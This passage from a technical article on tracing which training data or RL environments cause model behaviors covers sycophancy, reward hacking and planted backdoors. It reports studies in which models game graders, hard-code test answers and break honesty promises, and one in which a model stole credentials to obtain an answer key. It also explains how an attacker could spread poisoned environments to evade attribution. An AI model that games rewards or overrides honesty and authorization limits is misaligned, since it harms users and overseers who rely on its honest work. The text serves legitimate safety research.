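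Both studies measured the same versions of OLMo 3, so their results are comparable. Blank and colleagues also ran six challenges that name a specific wrong answer, but left these challenges out of their headline figures.

| Test of OLMo 3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank and colleagues, challenge without an alternative answer | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
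| Blank and colleagues, challenge naming a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, rebuttals to mathematical and medical answers | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, agreement with the user's opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, validation in personal advice and similar tests | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. When the user names a wrong answer, the fine-tuned model already gives in almost every time, so preference training can hardly raise the rate. The large increase appears only under vaguer pressure, which the fine-tuned model usually resists. Blank and colleagues argue that the choice of challenges does not affect their findings, because the models' ranking stays mostly the same. This supports their comparison of teacher models, but it does not show how much each training stage contributes.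 Averaged over all 17 challenges, the rate of giving in rises from 42.5% to 54.6%, so most of it was present before preference training.

The developers of Tülu 3, another open model, used judged pairs for preference training, which lowered sycophancy in both Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test and Blank and colleagues' test. When Blank and colleagues instead trained the fine-tuned version on strong–weak pairs, its sycophancy rate rose from 11% to 27%. Preference training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on who wrote the responses.

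Comparing stages in order has a weakness similar to redundancy masking, because it credits each stage only with what it adds to the stages before it. If supervised fine-tuning and preference training could each produce the behavior alone, fine-tuning would get all the credit because it comes first. The near-total sycophancy in the tests that name a wrong answer is consistent with this possibility. Checking it would require removing the sycophancy from the fine-tuned model and then applying the usual preference training, which neither study did.

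Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy and measured how strongly training samples from each stage matched it. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but OLMo 3 saw about 17 times as many fine-tuning examples, which they take as a sign of greater exposure. They acknowledge that these scores do not establish causes, and they did no retraining. The scores are also poorly suited to detecting the effect that Blank and colleagues found, because swapping the labels doesn't change the responses or their scores.

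Filtering can also fail when the model learned the behavior in an earlier training stage, even if the later-stage data contain neither redundant nor diluted causes of it. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 3 on a sample of 25,000 of its real training documents and looked for the sources of seven behaviors, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained wording like this, yet removing the top-ranked 10% of documents did not reduce the behavior. For most of the seven behaviors, removing even the top 25% worked no better than removing documents at random, with refusal of harmful requests the clear exception.

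Rosser and Lee then trained the model on coding problems alone, and most of the seven behaviors still appeared. They suspect that the model had already learned most of them before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant character that almost any fine-tuning brings out. This cannot explain the rise in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured, because swapping the labels in the preference data nearly eliminated the behavior.

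The largest increase that Yang and colleagues found in OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning was an 11.7-point rise in agreement with the user's opinions. It occurred in the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rather than in preference training. They could not score the data from that stage because OLMo 3's developers release only the prompts and rewards, and the model writes the responses itself during training.

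## Attribution experiments in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its own training data, and each update changes what it generates next. Removing one environment therefore changes the model's rollouts in all the others. The removal experiments on images, financial advice and preference pairs avoided this complication because the remaining data stayed the same.

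### Two meanings of removal

In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) distinguishes two ways to ask how a model would have turned out if it had not learned from a particular interaction. A replay keeps the rest of the record fixed, so the altered model trains on the same later data as the original. A conditional intervention keeps the record fixed only up to that interaction, after which the altered model continues on its own and collects new data. The two give the same answer when the training set is fixed, but they can differ in reinforcement learning.

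Leave-one-out retraining corresponds to the second question, since the developer reruns the whole learning process without one environment. Influence functions and similar gradient methods usually correspond to the first, because they use the rollouts from the original run.

The environments P and Q show how far the answers can diverge. Suppose the model hard-codes its answers on 2% of test tasks before training. In each round, each environment doubles that rate, until it levels off at 32%. By then the model hard-codes its answer in every attempt in P and Q, so GRPO has no signal.

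| Rounds completed | P and Q | Rerun without P | Replay without P's rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 32% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 32% | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 32% | 32% | 8% |
| 10 | 32% | 32% | 8% |

In the rerun without P, Q's rollouts provide the reinforcement that P's would have. The habit takes four rounds to reach 32% instead of two, but the final model is the same, so P's leave-one-out score is zero. The replay includes only Q's contribution to the original run, in which Q's rollouts doubled the habit's rate twice before it leveled off. The rate therefore stops at 8% in the replay, and P scores 24 points. Q would get the same two scores if the developer removed Q instead of P.

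Both results are correct. The rerun shows that repairing P alone would not have prevented the habit, and the replay shows that P's rollouts contributed to it in this run. However, a replay can also give zero. If the original record contained four doublings from Q, the replay without P would also reach 32%.

Compensation takes time, so P's score depends on how long the rerun trains. The score is 24 points if training stops after two rounds and 16 if it stops after three. A developer who shortens test runs to save computing power could conclude that P is essential when a full run would show it is not.

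Removing an environment can also have a larger effect in a rerun than in a replay. Suppose the model never tries hard-coding in Q unless it has learned to in P. Without P, the rerun produces no hard-coded attempts for Q to reward, so the habit never develops. The replay still contains the original model's hard-coded attempts in Q, so it understates how much the habit depended on P. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such feedback as "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which a strategy that the model tries early gains an advantage over other strategies.

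### What the training record leaves out

For a very small change in how much the model learns from one interaction, Rege derives the relation

effect of intervention = average effect of replay + Σ (change in the probability of c) × B(c).

The sum runs over every possible continuation c of the training run, and B(c) is the final model's behavior after that continuation. A replay misses this second term, which is large when the change makes different rollouts likely and those rollouts lead to a different final behavior.

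The two effects can have opposite signs. Rege proves this in a two-round case of a bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of reward. An early bad choice can look harmful in a replay, yet it may have steered the learner toward a better choice in the next round, a benefit that a conditional intervention includes.

More replays do not solve the problem in general. Rege constructs learning processes that have the same result for every possible replay and the same original probability for each continuation, but respond differently to an intervention. The recorded data are enough when the learner influences later data only through its own actions. Many training environments come close to this condition because their tasks and verifiers don't change with the model. An analyst could then weight each recorded continuation by how much more or less likely the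 altered model would have been to produce it.

These weights can become impractical over a long run. If the altered model is 1% less likely to write each of 1,000 recorded rollouts, the weight of the whole record is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The calculation also fails if the choice of tasks depends on the model's current abilities in a way the analyst does not know.

Rege does identify a favorable case for replay. When the learning rate is small and no choice is nearly certain or nearly impossible, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate. But this result concerns a slight reweighting of one interaction, and it doesn't establish that the gap is also small when removing an environment that supplied thousands of rollouts.

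### Removing rollouts that taught a planted trigger

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a behavior with a known cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write the meaningless string "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". Nautiyal first introduced the association with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on ten examples, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO, giving a large bonus reward to some of the rollouts that contained the string. Nautiyal measured the strength of the behavior as the share of 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz" that made the model write the string.

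To check that these boosted rollouts mattered, Nautiyal removed them all and retrained the model. Nautiyal then compared it with a model retrained after removing the same number of randomly chosen rollouts that had received no bonus.

| Random seed | Fall after removing all boosted rollouts | Fall after removing random rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35 points | 0 points |
| 1 | 15 points | 0 points |
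| 2 | 30 points | 0 points |

The random removals rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that removing any set of training data of this size weakens the behavior. With 20 prompts, the falls correspond to seven, three and six fewer responses containing the string. This measure is coarse, but all three changes were decreases and the controls did not change.

The behavior also had a second source, the supervised examples. They can explain why, on seed 0, the model still wrote the string in response to about 65% of the prompts after Nautiyal had removed the boosted rollouts. The 35-point fall therefore measures how much the bonus added to a model that had already learned the association, not how strongly the bonus could have taught the behavior without those examples.

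This leave-group-out test provides little evidence about redundancy within the group. Nautiyal did not try removing just one boosted rollout, or half of them, so the behavior could have depended on all of them or on a small fraction. Nautiyal also does not specify whether the retrained models generated new rollouts after the removal or reused the recorded ones, so the scores could apply to either of Rege's two questions.

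The removal results also come from an earlier setup. It used the same bonus, share of eligible rollouts and number of steps as the main experiment, but applied the bonus throughout training rather than only during the first 200 steps. Those runs predate Nautiyal's checks that each run had started fresh and finished completely, so the evidence for the cause is good but somewhat indirect.

### Gradient rankings that mostly measure size

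In the main experiment, Nautiyal tested whether gradients could identify the roughly 1,400 to 1,500 boosted rollouts among the 16,000 in each run. Each method selected as many rollouts as had received the bonus and was scored on the share of its selections that had received it. As a control, Nautiyal ranked the rollouts by gradient size, using no information about the behavior.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
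| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to the gradient of the behavior | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Random order | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |

The similarity ranking did more than four times as well as chance, but so did ranking by gradient size. Two other established methods gave similar results. On two of the three seeds, gradient size alone matched or beat every method that targeted the behavior.

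GRPO learns only from reward differences among attempts at the same task, and a bonus for some of the attempts creates such a difference. A large gradient indicates that training happened at that step, regardless of what the model learned. Among the first 200 steps, between 43% and 47% of rollouts had received the bonus, and every method scored within about three percentage points of that base rate.

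This failure is partly due to the design, since all 16 rollouts in a step shared one gradient and no ranking could separate them. Nautiyal therefore also computed a gradient for each rollout. The text of the original rollouts was not in the training logs, so this test used new rollouts from a model saved at step 100. It measured how often a ranking placed a response with the planted string above a response from the same group without it. Chance is 50%.

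After Nautiyal adjusted for fluency, the probability the model assigns to a response, similarity to the behavior gave 49%, 62% and 63% on the three seeds, and gradient size gave 73%, 52% and 74%. With a second sample from the same seed-1 model, the 62% fell to 53%, indistinguishable from chance. An audit based on one run could therefore have concluded either that a measure beat chance or that it did not.

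The behavior also varied between runs with identical settings. The three runs of the main experiment ended with the string in 100%, 40% and 70% of responses, a standard deviation of 30 points. If that estimate is right, placing a five-point effect two standard errors from zero would take 288 unpaired runs with an item and 288 without it. Many rollouts and most single environments could have real effects smaller than five points.

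Nautiyal deliberately concentrated the cause so that an attribution method could find it. The string is also easy to see, and a text search combined with the reward record would identify nearly all the boosted rollouts. Even so, the gradient methods did poorly, for reasons unrelated to redundancy. A developer whose gradient scores don't single out one environment therefore can't conclude that several environments are responsible for the behavior.

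The gradient of the planted string alone consistently pointed partly in the same direction as the gradient of the behavior in real responses, with cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Nautiyal suggests scoring individual tokens instead of whole rollouts, though this might not work for a behavior like sycophancy that has no characteristic string.

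### Why variety may produce redundancy

According to NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques*, the company trained Nemotron 3 Super on 37 data sets with 21 verifiers, producing about 1.2 million rollouts, or an average of about 32,000 per data set. A strategy that works on most of these data sets is reinforced during much more of training than a trick that works on only one.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the mechanism with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates a trait's spread to its covariance with success, or in training, with reward. When a trait tends to appear in higher-scoring rollouts, updates make it more common, even if the verifier does not reward the trait itself. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, the equation closely tracked how common the trait became. A trait that appeared in none of the possible responses could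 not spread, however useful it would have been.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring training pressures. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking that is initially very rare can dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

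To see how this hypothesis relates to redundancy masking, suppose a training run has 1,000 updates, divided equally among its environments. Every update strengthens both a shortcut that works only in the update's environment and a general strategy of doing whatever the grader seems to want. Each takes hold once 250 updates have strengthened it.

| Environments | Updates from each | Does each local shortcut take hold? | Environments needed for the general strategy | Slack |
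| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 250 | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | No | 3 | 7 |
| 40 | 25 | No | 10 | 30 |

With four environments, leave-one-out works for the local shortcuts because removing an environment visibly removes its shortcut. The general strategy survives each removal, so every environment scores zero for it. With 40 environments, the local shortcuts never develop, and a developer would have to remove 31 environments to prevent the general strategy. If the remaining environments received the lost updates, even one environment would be enough to sustain the general strategy.

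The case assumes that what the model learns in one environment transfers fully to the others. The hypothesis itself also depends on transfer, since, as one reader commented on *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking has the advantage only if it transfers better than the model can learn local skills. Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments. A variety of environments could therefore make harmless skills redundant in the same way, so a zero score would not indicate that a general strategy was harmful.

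### Evidence that models learn to follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

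They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preference. Tests of coding style gave a similar result. Across 14 evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, but its behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve a grader. Training another model specifically to cheat on tests raised the average shift in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 points.

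Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen this tendency because following the grader scores well in many environments. Their results fit that explanation but do not separate it from the effect of longer training, since the late version of o3 had trained both for longer and in more environments. The study did not compare runs with different numbers of environments, or remove any environment to find out which ones had produced the tendency.

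The result may not extend to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to OLMo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning stage and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether variety was the reason.

### Developers' tests of groups of environments

An OpenAI study comes closer to testing redundancy, though for good behavior. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations in several fields, including health, science and education, to encourage traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that mixing a small share of this data into ordinary training improved results on 44 of 53 benchmarks.

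The researchers also trained on only part of the data. Training on health conversations alone was enough to improve results on tests of deception and reward hacking. Results on health benchmarks still improved when the training data included no health or science conversations.

This resembles P and Q, where either environment could teach the habit. But full redundancy requires the benchmark to improve just as much without the health data, not merely to improve. If leaving out the health conversations halved the gain on health benchmarks, those conversations would still have a large leave-group-out score.

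In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments in which they knew a model could cheat. In simulated security tests, the trained model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such unauthorized attacks. The trained model behaved well in tests with no clear grader and no reward for misconduct, which suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pursuing reward more than 80 separate tricks.

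The comparison scores the whole block of training. It does not divide the effect among the 80 environments, and it includes everything else the model learned in them. Ten environments may have been enough to produce the effect, or a few particularly bad ones may have caused most of the harm. A developer would need runs with smaller sets to distinguish these possibilities.

An earlier Anthropic study from 2025 used real production coding environments and documents about reward hacking, and found that models that learned to cheat also became misaligned on unrelated tests. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists three measures that worked against this misalignment, including preventing the cheating. Preventing it removes the suspected cause from all environments at once, so redundancy cannot hide the effect, but the result does not show what each environment contributes. Golechha,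 Black and Bloom later reproduced part of the finding with open code in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

Developers can also look for the source of a behavior during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment across training steps and using them to investigate how training contributes to a behavior. This can narrow the search by showing when the behavior appeared. With P and Q, however, the habit grows in both environments at once, so developers could not tell from its timing that either environment alone could have taught it.

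OpenAI traced the goblin habit to a particular reward, and Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 with and without a few environments, but both cases involved other changes. None of these studies varied the number of environments that teach the same behavior and then removed one. The claim that redundant environments mask each other's effects in large-scale reinforcement learning is therefore an inference from the theory and from experiments on other kinds of training.

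## Methods for finding a jointly responsible set

Leave-one-out attribution fails in the 40-environment case because at least seven of the eight flawed environments remain in training in every test. To measure what one flawed environment contributes, a developer has to train with and without it while most of the other flawed environments are absent, but the developer doesn't know which environments are flawed.

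### Training on random subsets

The developer can choose the environments for each training run at random, including each one independently with probability p, and measure how often the finished model hard-codes its answers. Each of the 40 environments gets a score equal to the average rate over the runs that included it minus the average over the runs that left it out, so every run contributes to all 40 scores.

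Several established measures are averages of this kind, with different weights for small and large subsets. To compare them, let the full effect of 40 points count as 1.

An item's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the items can be added. A flawed environment changes the outcome only if it is the third flawed one added, and each of the eight is equally likely to be third. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/8, or 5 points, while a sound environment's is zero. Calculating the values exactly requires the outcome for all 2⁴⁰ subsets, more than a trillion, so a developer has to estimate them from a sample.

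The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, which is equivalent to setting p = 1/2. A flawed environment makes a difference in 21 of the 128 combinations of the other seven, so its value is 21/128, or about 0.16. Unlike the eight Shapley values, which add up to the full effect, the eight Banzhaf values add up to 1.31.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, define a more general measure, the average marginal effect. It is the average of

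B(S with i) − B(S),

where S is a random subset without item i. To draw S, they first pick p from a chosen distribution and then include each other item with that probability. If p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the result is the Shapley value. In most of their experiments they pick p from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which would give each flawed environment 0.15.

### Why the inclusion rate matters

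At a fixed p, a flawed environment makes a difference when exactly two of the other seven are in the run. The average effect of including it is therefore

C(7,2) × p² × (1 − p)⁵,

where C(7,2) = 21 is the number of ways to choose two environments from seven.

| Inclusion rate p | Effect of one flawed environment | In percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 5.0 |
| 2/7 (about 0.29) | 0.32 | 12.7 |
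| 0.5 | 0.16 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | 0.007 |

The effect is largest at p = 2/7, where a run contains on average two of the other seven flawed environments. At p = 0.9, the subsets are so close to the full training set that the scores are nearly as uninformative as leave-one-out scores.

With 200 runs at p = 2/7, about 57 include a given flawed environment and 143 do not. The habit appears in 64% of the runs that include it and 32% of the others. This difference is 4.3 standard errors from zero if the random choice of subsets is the only source of noise, and 3.8 if there is also seed noise of ten percentage points. If the developer flags every environment whose score is more than two standard errors above zero, they will on average miss 0.3 of the eight flawed environments and flag 0.7 of the 32 sound ones. They can then check the result by retraining without the flagged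 environments. At p = 0.9 with the same seed noise, they would need nearly 100 million runs to put the difference even two standard errors from zero.

The runs at p = 2/7 are also shorter, because each contains only about 11 environments. If training time is proportional to the number of environments, 200 of them take as much computation as 57 full runs. The developer should not pad them to full length, because extra visits to the remaining environments could make up for the missing ones.

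The best rate for n interchangeable flawed environments and a threshold of t is (t − 1)/(n − 1), but developers usually don't know n or t. Spreading the runs over several rates, as Lin and colleagues do, protects against choosing a bad one. In this case, about 550 runs divided equally among their four rates give the same 3.8 standard errors as 200 runs at the best rate.

### Tests on planted poison

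Lin and colleagues tested their measure on data they had poisoned. In one experiment, they put a trigger on 50 of 50,000 images. Models trained on a random half of the data misclassified a triggered test image as confidently as models trained on nearly all of it, so each image's leave-one-out score must have been close to zero.

To keep the number of runs down, they assume that only k of the N items matter and that k is much smaller than N. They then fit all the scores at once with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The number of runs needed grows as k × log N. To limit false alarms, they add a decoy variable for each item, drawn the same way but with no effect on training, and flag only items that clearly outscore their decoys.

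The results below come from models trained from scratch. Precision is the share of flagged items that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned items that the method flagged.

| Poisoned items | Approximate runs | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 of 4,960 images | 980 | 96% | 100% |
| 20 of 49,970 images | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |
| 50 of 50,000 images | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
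| 10 of 3,578 contributors | 1,900 | 100% | 79% |

Nearly everything on the lists was poisoned, but two of the lists omitted more than 40% of the poison. When the cause is redundant, the omitted examples may be enough to produce the behavior. In the 50-image experiment, deleting the roughly 27 images that the method found would leave about 23, and a random half of the 50 had been enough for the full backdoor. The developer might have to repeat the procedure on the remaining data.

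The constants from these experiments, and from a second series that fine-tuned an existing model on each subset, would imply between 340 and 2,000 runs for the 40-environment case. They rest on the assumption that only a small fraction of the environments are flawed, which fits this case poorly because eight of 40 is not a small fraction. The assumption fits better if a few flawed environments are hidden among several hundred.

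A developer can use one set of runs to study many behaviors, and only has to measure the finished models again for each one. Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors in the same data, using 20 images for each. The method identified each backdoor's images with 96% to 97% precision.

They also sampled data in groups, which would suit environments that share a builder or template. In a test on product reviews, they sorted 300,000 users into 300 groups and randomized both the groups and the users within them. With about 1,500 runs, this method identified 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false alarms, while sampling users individually identified none.

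### Credit that shrinks as copies multiply

The Shapley value divides a fixed amount of credit among everything that could have earned it. In Bai and Zhi's model, where one point is enough to cover its group, each of m interchangeable points gets ρ/m, where ρ is the value lost when the whole group is removed. A point's Banzhaf value falls much faster as the group grows. Brajovic and colleagues show that each of m such points gets the group's value divided by 2ᵐ⁻¹. With eight copies, each point gets 1/8 of the group's value under Shapley and 1/128 under Banzhaf.

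An attacker can exploit this by spreading the poison across more environments. If 80 environments share the flaw instead of eight and the threshold is still three, each one's Shapley value drops from 5 points to 0.5. A developer who flags only environments above a fixed score would miss them all, although together they still account for all 40 points.

A lower inclusion rate recovers the signal but requires more runs. At p = 2/7, the effect of one of the 80 environments is nearly zero, because nearly every run contains far more than three others. At p = 2/79, the effect is 0.27, almost as large as in the original case. But each environment then appears in only about one run in 40, so the number of runs must grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

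Even an exact Shapley value does not show whether an item is redundant. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) proves this for collections of AI models that work together. If two models give identical answers and either one alone earns the full score of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, even though removing just one would not lower the score. The proof is about models, not training data, but the same arithmetic applies to environments P and Q.

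In the 40-environment case, each flawed environment has a Shapley value of 1/8 whether the threshold is one, three or eight, so the developer can't tell from the values whether ending the habit takes eight removals, six or one. The values would also be 1/8 if the cause were diluted and each of the eight environments added 5 points by itself. They help the developer decide which environments to inspect, but the developer still has to remove environments together to find out how many removals are needed.

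### Estimating joint effects from gradients

A developer who can't afford hundreds of runs may try to estimate joint effects from one trained model. To the usual sum of single effects, the interaction-aware influence functions of Heo and colleagues add a term for every pair. Let uₐ be the estimated shift in the model's parameters due to item a (before division by the number of items N), and let H_f describe how the measured error f curves as the parameters change. The term for items a and b is

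κ(a, b) = uₐᵀ H_f u_b.

The estimated change in error from removing a group S is the usual sum plus 1/(2N²) times the total of κ over all pairs in S, including each item paired with itself. If the error curves upward in every direction, κ is positive when removing either item would change the model in a similar way, and negative when the changes oppose each other. For a group of similar items, the pairwise part grows with the square of the group's size, while the usual sum grows only in proportion to size, so the estimate can account for a group whose joint removal does more damage than its members' scores suggest.

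For simple classifiers, similar examples overlap only if they have the same label. Those with different labels complement each other, because together they mark where the boundary between the classes should lie.

Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining for six combinations of data set and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. They built groups of similar examples, on which older estimates often fail, and measured the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing each group. Ordinary influence functions did well on handwritten digits, but their correlation was close to zero in the harder cases. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67.

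They also used it to choose fine-tuning data for the open language model Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples with the pairwise term gave an average score of 66.9 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selection by individual scores alone. This is good evidence that the term detects overlap, though selecting useful data is a different task from tracing a habit.

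The pairwise term can't detect anything on a flat plateau and hardly helps even when the plateau is slightly rounded. For example, we can use the smooth curve from earlier, 0.40/(1 + e^(−2(k − 2.5))), where k is the number of flawed environments present. From its slope and curvature at k = 8, we can estimate the effect of removing six of the eight environments.

| Estimate | Predicted fall in hard-coding |
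| --- | --- |
| Slope only | 0.008 points |
| Slope and curvature | 0.056 points |
| Actual fall on the curve | 29 points |

The curvature makes the estimate seven times larger, but still about 500 times too small. Another problem in reinforcement learning is that gradient scores may mostly reflect how much training happened at a step. The method takes little compute because it needs no retraining, and it works best where the data overlap but each item still has some measurable effect.

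### Searching for the smallest set that changes the outcome

A developer can search for a set whose removal would change the outcome, instead of scoring a known group. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) do this for single predictions by text classifiers in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*. Their basic method uses influence functions to estimate how much each training example pushes the model toward its prediction. It then adds examples to the proposed set, starting with the largest estimate, until the estimates total enough to reverse the prediction.

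An improved version estimates the model without that set, recalculates the influences, and searches within that set for a smaller one. It stops after 2.3 rounds on average. On movie reviews represented as word counts, it reduced the average set from 247 examples to 151.

The developer can check a proposed set by retraining once without it. For the movie reviews, the method proposed a set for 78% of test predictions, and retraining reversed all of those predictions. For graded essays, it proposed a set for only about 10%. For tweets represented by a neural network's features, it proposed a set for 90%, but retraining failed to reverse about a quarter of those predictions. All the classifiers were logistic regressions, for which influence functions are relatively reliable.

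In the 40-environment case, the search would find nothing, because every influence is zero and the running total never gets closer to reversing the outcome. The failure is visible but ambiguous, since the method also returns an empty answer when no small set exists. Either masking or the absence of a small set could explain the low success rate on essays.

A developer who wants to repair every faulty verifier can't stop after finding the smallest set that reverses a prediction. Yang and colleagues note that several distinct sets may each be enough to reverse it. The 40-environment case has 28 such sets of six, and each leaves two flawed environments in place.

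### Removing items one at a time and refitting

Greedy removal deletes the item with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates every remaining item's effect, and repeats. Refitting lets it get past masking. In the earlier regression with outliers A and B, greedy removal deletes B first because B has the largest individual effect. After the refit, removing A lowers the slope from 0.82 to −1, so A now has by far the largest effect and is deleted next.

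Huang and colleagues compared this procedure with methods that calculate each point's effect only once. On the simulated data with ten outliers, where the one-pass search had failed, greedy removal selected exactly those ten.

Masking also occurred in real data. One data set contains 65,539 measurements of the activity of two genes in the mouse visual cortex. The fitted line slopes upward, and the goal was to reverse the slope by removing at most 1% of the points. The one-pass methods removed 656 points, and the slope was still positive. Greedy removal reversed it by removing 172. In a set of 340 house sales, greedy removal reversed the apparent effect of a larger swimming pool on the price by removing three houses, while the one-pass methods again failed.

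Huang and colleagues tested greedy removal on linear regression, where a formula replaces most of the refitting. It passed all their tests, and they found failures only in data constructed to defeat it. The search took about 75 seconds with 75,000 points and 50 variables.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, extended the comparison to a classifier and a small neural network. Recalculating the scores after each removal found more influential sets for every model and set size they tried. They also explain why clusters of identical points are so hard to find. If a regression contains c copies of a point, removing them all has

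c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. Here h is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly the point pulls the fitted line toward itself. For five copies with a leverage of 0.19 each, the ratio is 81, when simple addition would predict 5.

Hu and colleagues prove that greedy removal can fail on such clusters. If another point has a larger individual effect than any of the copies, the procedure removes that point first, even when the copies form the most influential set. It never puts a point back, so it cannot correct the mistake.

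For a model without a convenient formula, exact greedy removal takes many training runs. In the 40-environment case, the first round takes 40 runs, the second takes 39, and six rounds take 225. Scores in the early rounds are all zero apart from seed noise, so the developer is effectively choosing environments to remove at random. On average, the developer must remove about 23 environments to remove five flawed ones. The three remaining flawed environments then score 40 points each, but by that time the developer has trained nearly 700 models and removed about 18 sound environments.

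The useful part of this result is that scores become informative once exactly three flawed environments are left. A developer can reach that point with far fewer runs by searching for the threshold directly:

1. Put the 40 environments in random order. Use a binary search to find the smallest number j such that training on the first j produces the habit. This takes at most six runs. Environment j must be flawed, and the ones before it include exactly two flawed environments.
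2. Train on the first j − 1 environments plus one of the later ones, and repeat for each later environment. The habit appears only if the added environment is flawed.
3. Take two of the environments now known to be flawed, together with some known to be sound, and add each of the first j − 1 in turn. This finds the two flawed environments that remain.

The last two steps together take 39 runs, so the whole search takes at most 45. With seed noise of ten points, about one of the 45 runs would land on the wrong side of a 20% cutoff. Training every model twice and averaging the results reduces the expected number of errors to 0.1 but requires 90 runs.

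This search takes few runs because the example has a sharp threshold and interchangeable flawed environments. With a diluted cause, adding one environment would never produce a clear jump. If the environments differ greatly in strength, adding a weak one might not cross the threshold, and the developer would wrongly consider it sound. Testing random subsets takes more runs but depends less on these assumptions.

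### Testing environments that share a suspected flaw

Developers can use their knowledge of how the environments work to avoid most of the search. A developer who suspects that certain environments share a flaw can check the guess with two training runs, one with the whole group removed or repaired and one on the group alone. In the 40-environment case, three runs, including the full run for comparison, are enough to confirm a correct guess. The behavior's rate is 40% with all environments, 0% without the group and 40% with the group alone.

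The tests can succeed even if the guess is incomplete:

| Flawed environments in the guessed group | Rate after removing the group | Rate after training on the group alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 to 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 to 8 | 0% | 40% |

The middle row is direct evidence of redundancy. The group can produce the habit, but the habit survives without it, so there must be another source. A developer who only tested removing the group would have wrongly concluded that the group was not responsible.

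A developer with only weak suspicions about the cause learns more from training on small groups of environments than from removing them. If the developer picked eight of the 40 environments at random, removing them would end the habit about once in 5,400 attempts, while training on those eight alone would produce it about 18% of the time.

An advantage of repairing a group over deleting it is that the tasks and the amount of training stay the same, much as the texts did in the label swap by Blank and colleagues. Training on a group alone changes much more, because the model may lack skills it would have learned from the rest of the training and may never try the flawed strategy.

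During such a run, a developer could record the same data as *SimHack* (2026), which uses two environments built from the same programming problems, each with a deliberate loophole. A model earns the full reward by solving the problem or by passing the loophole's weaker check. The researchers label every attempt as a hack, a correct solution or neither, and save the labels at each training step. From these labels, a developer can tell whether the group creates the habit or only preserves one that the model already had.

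### Where the groups come from

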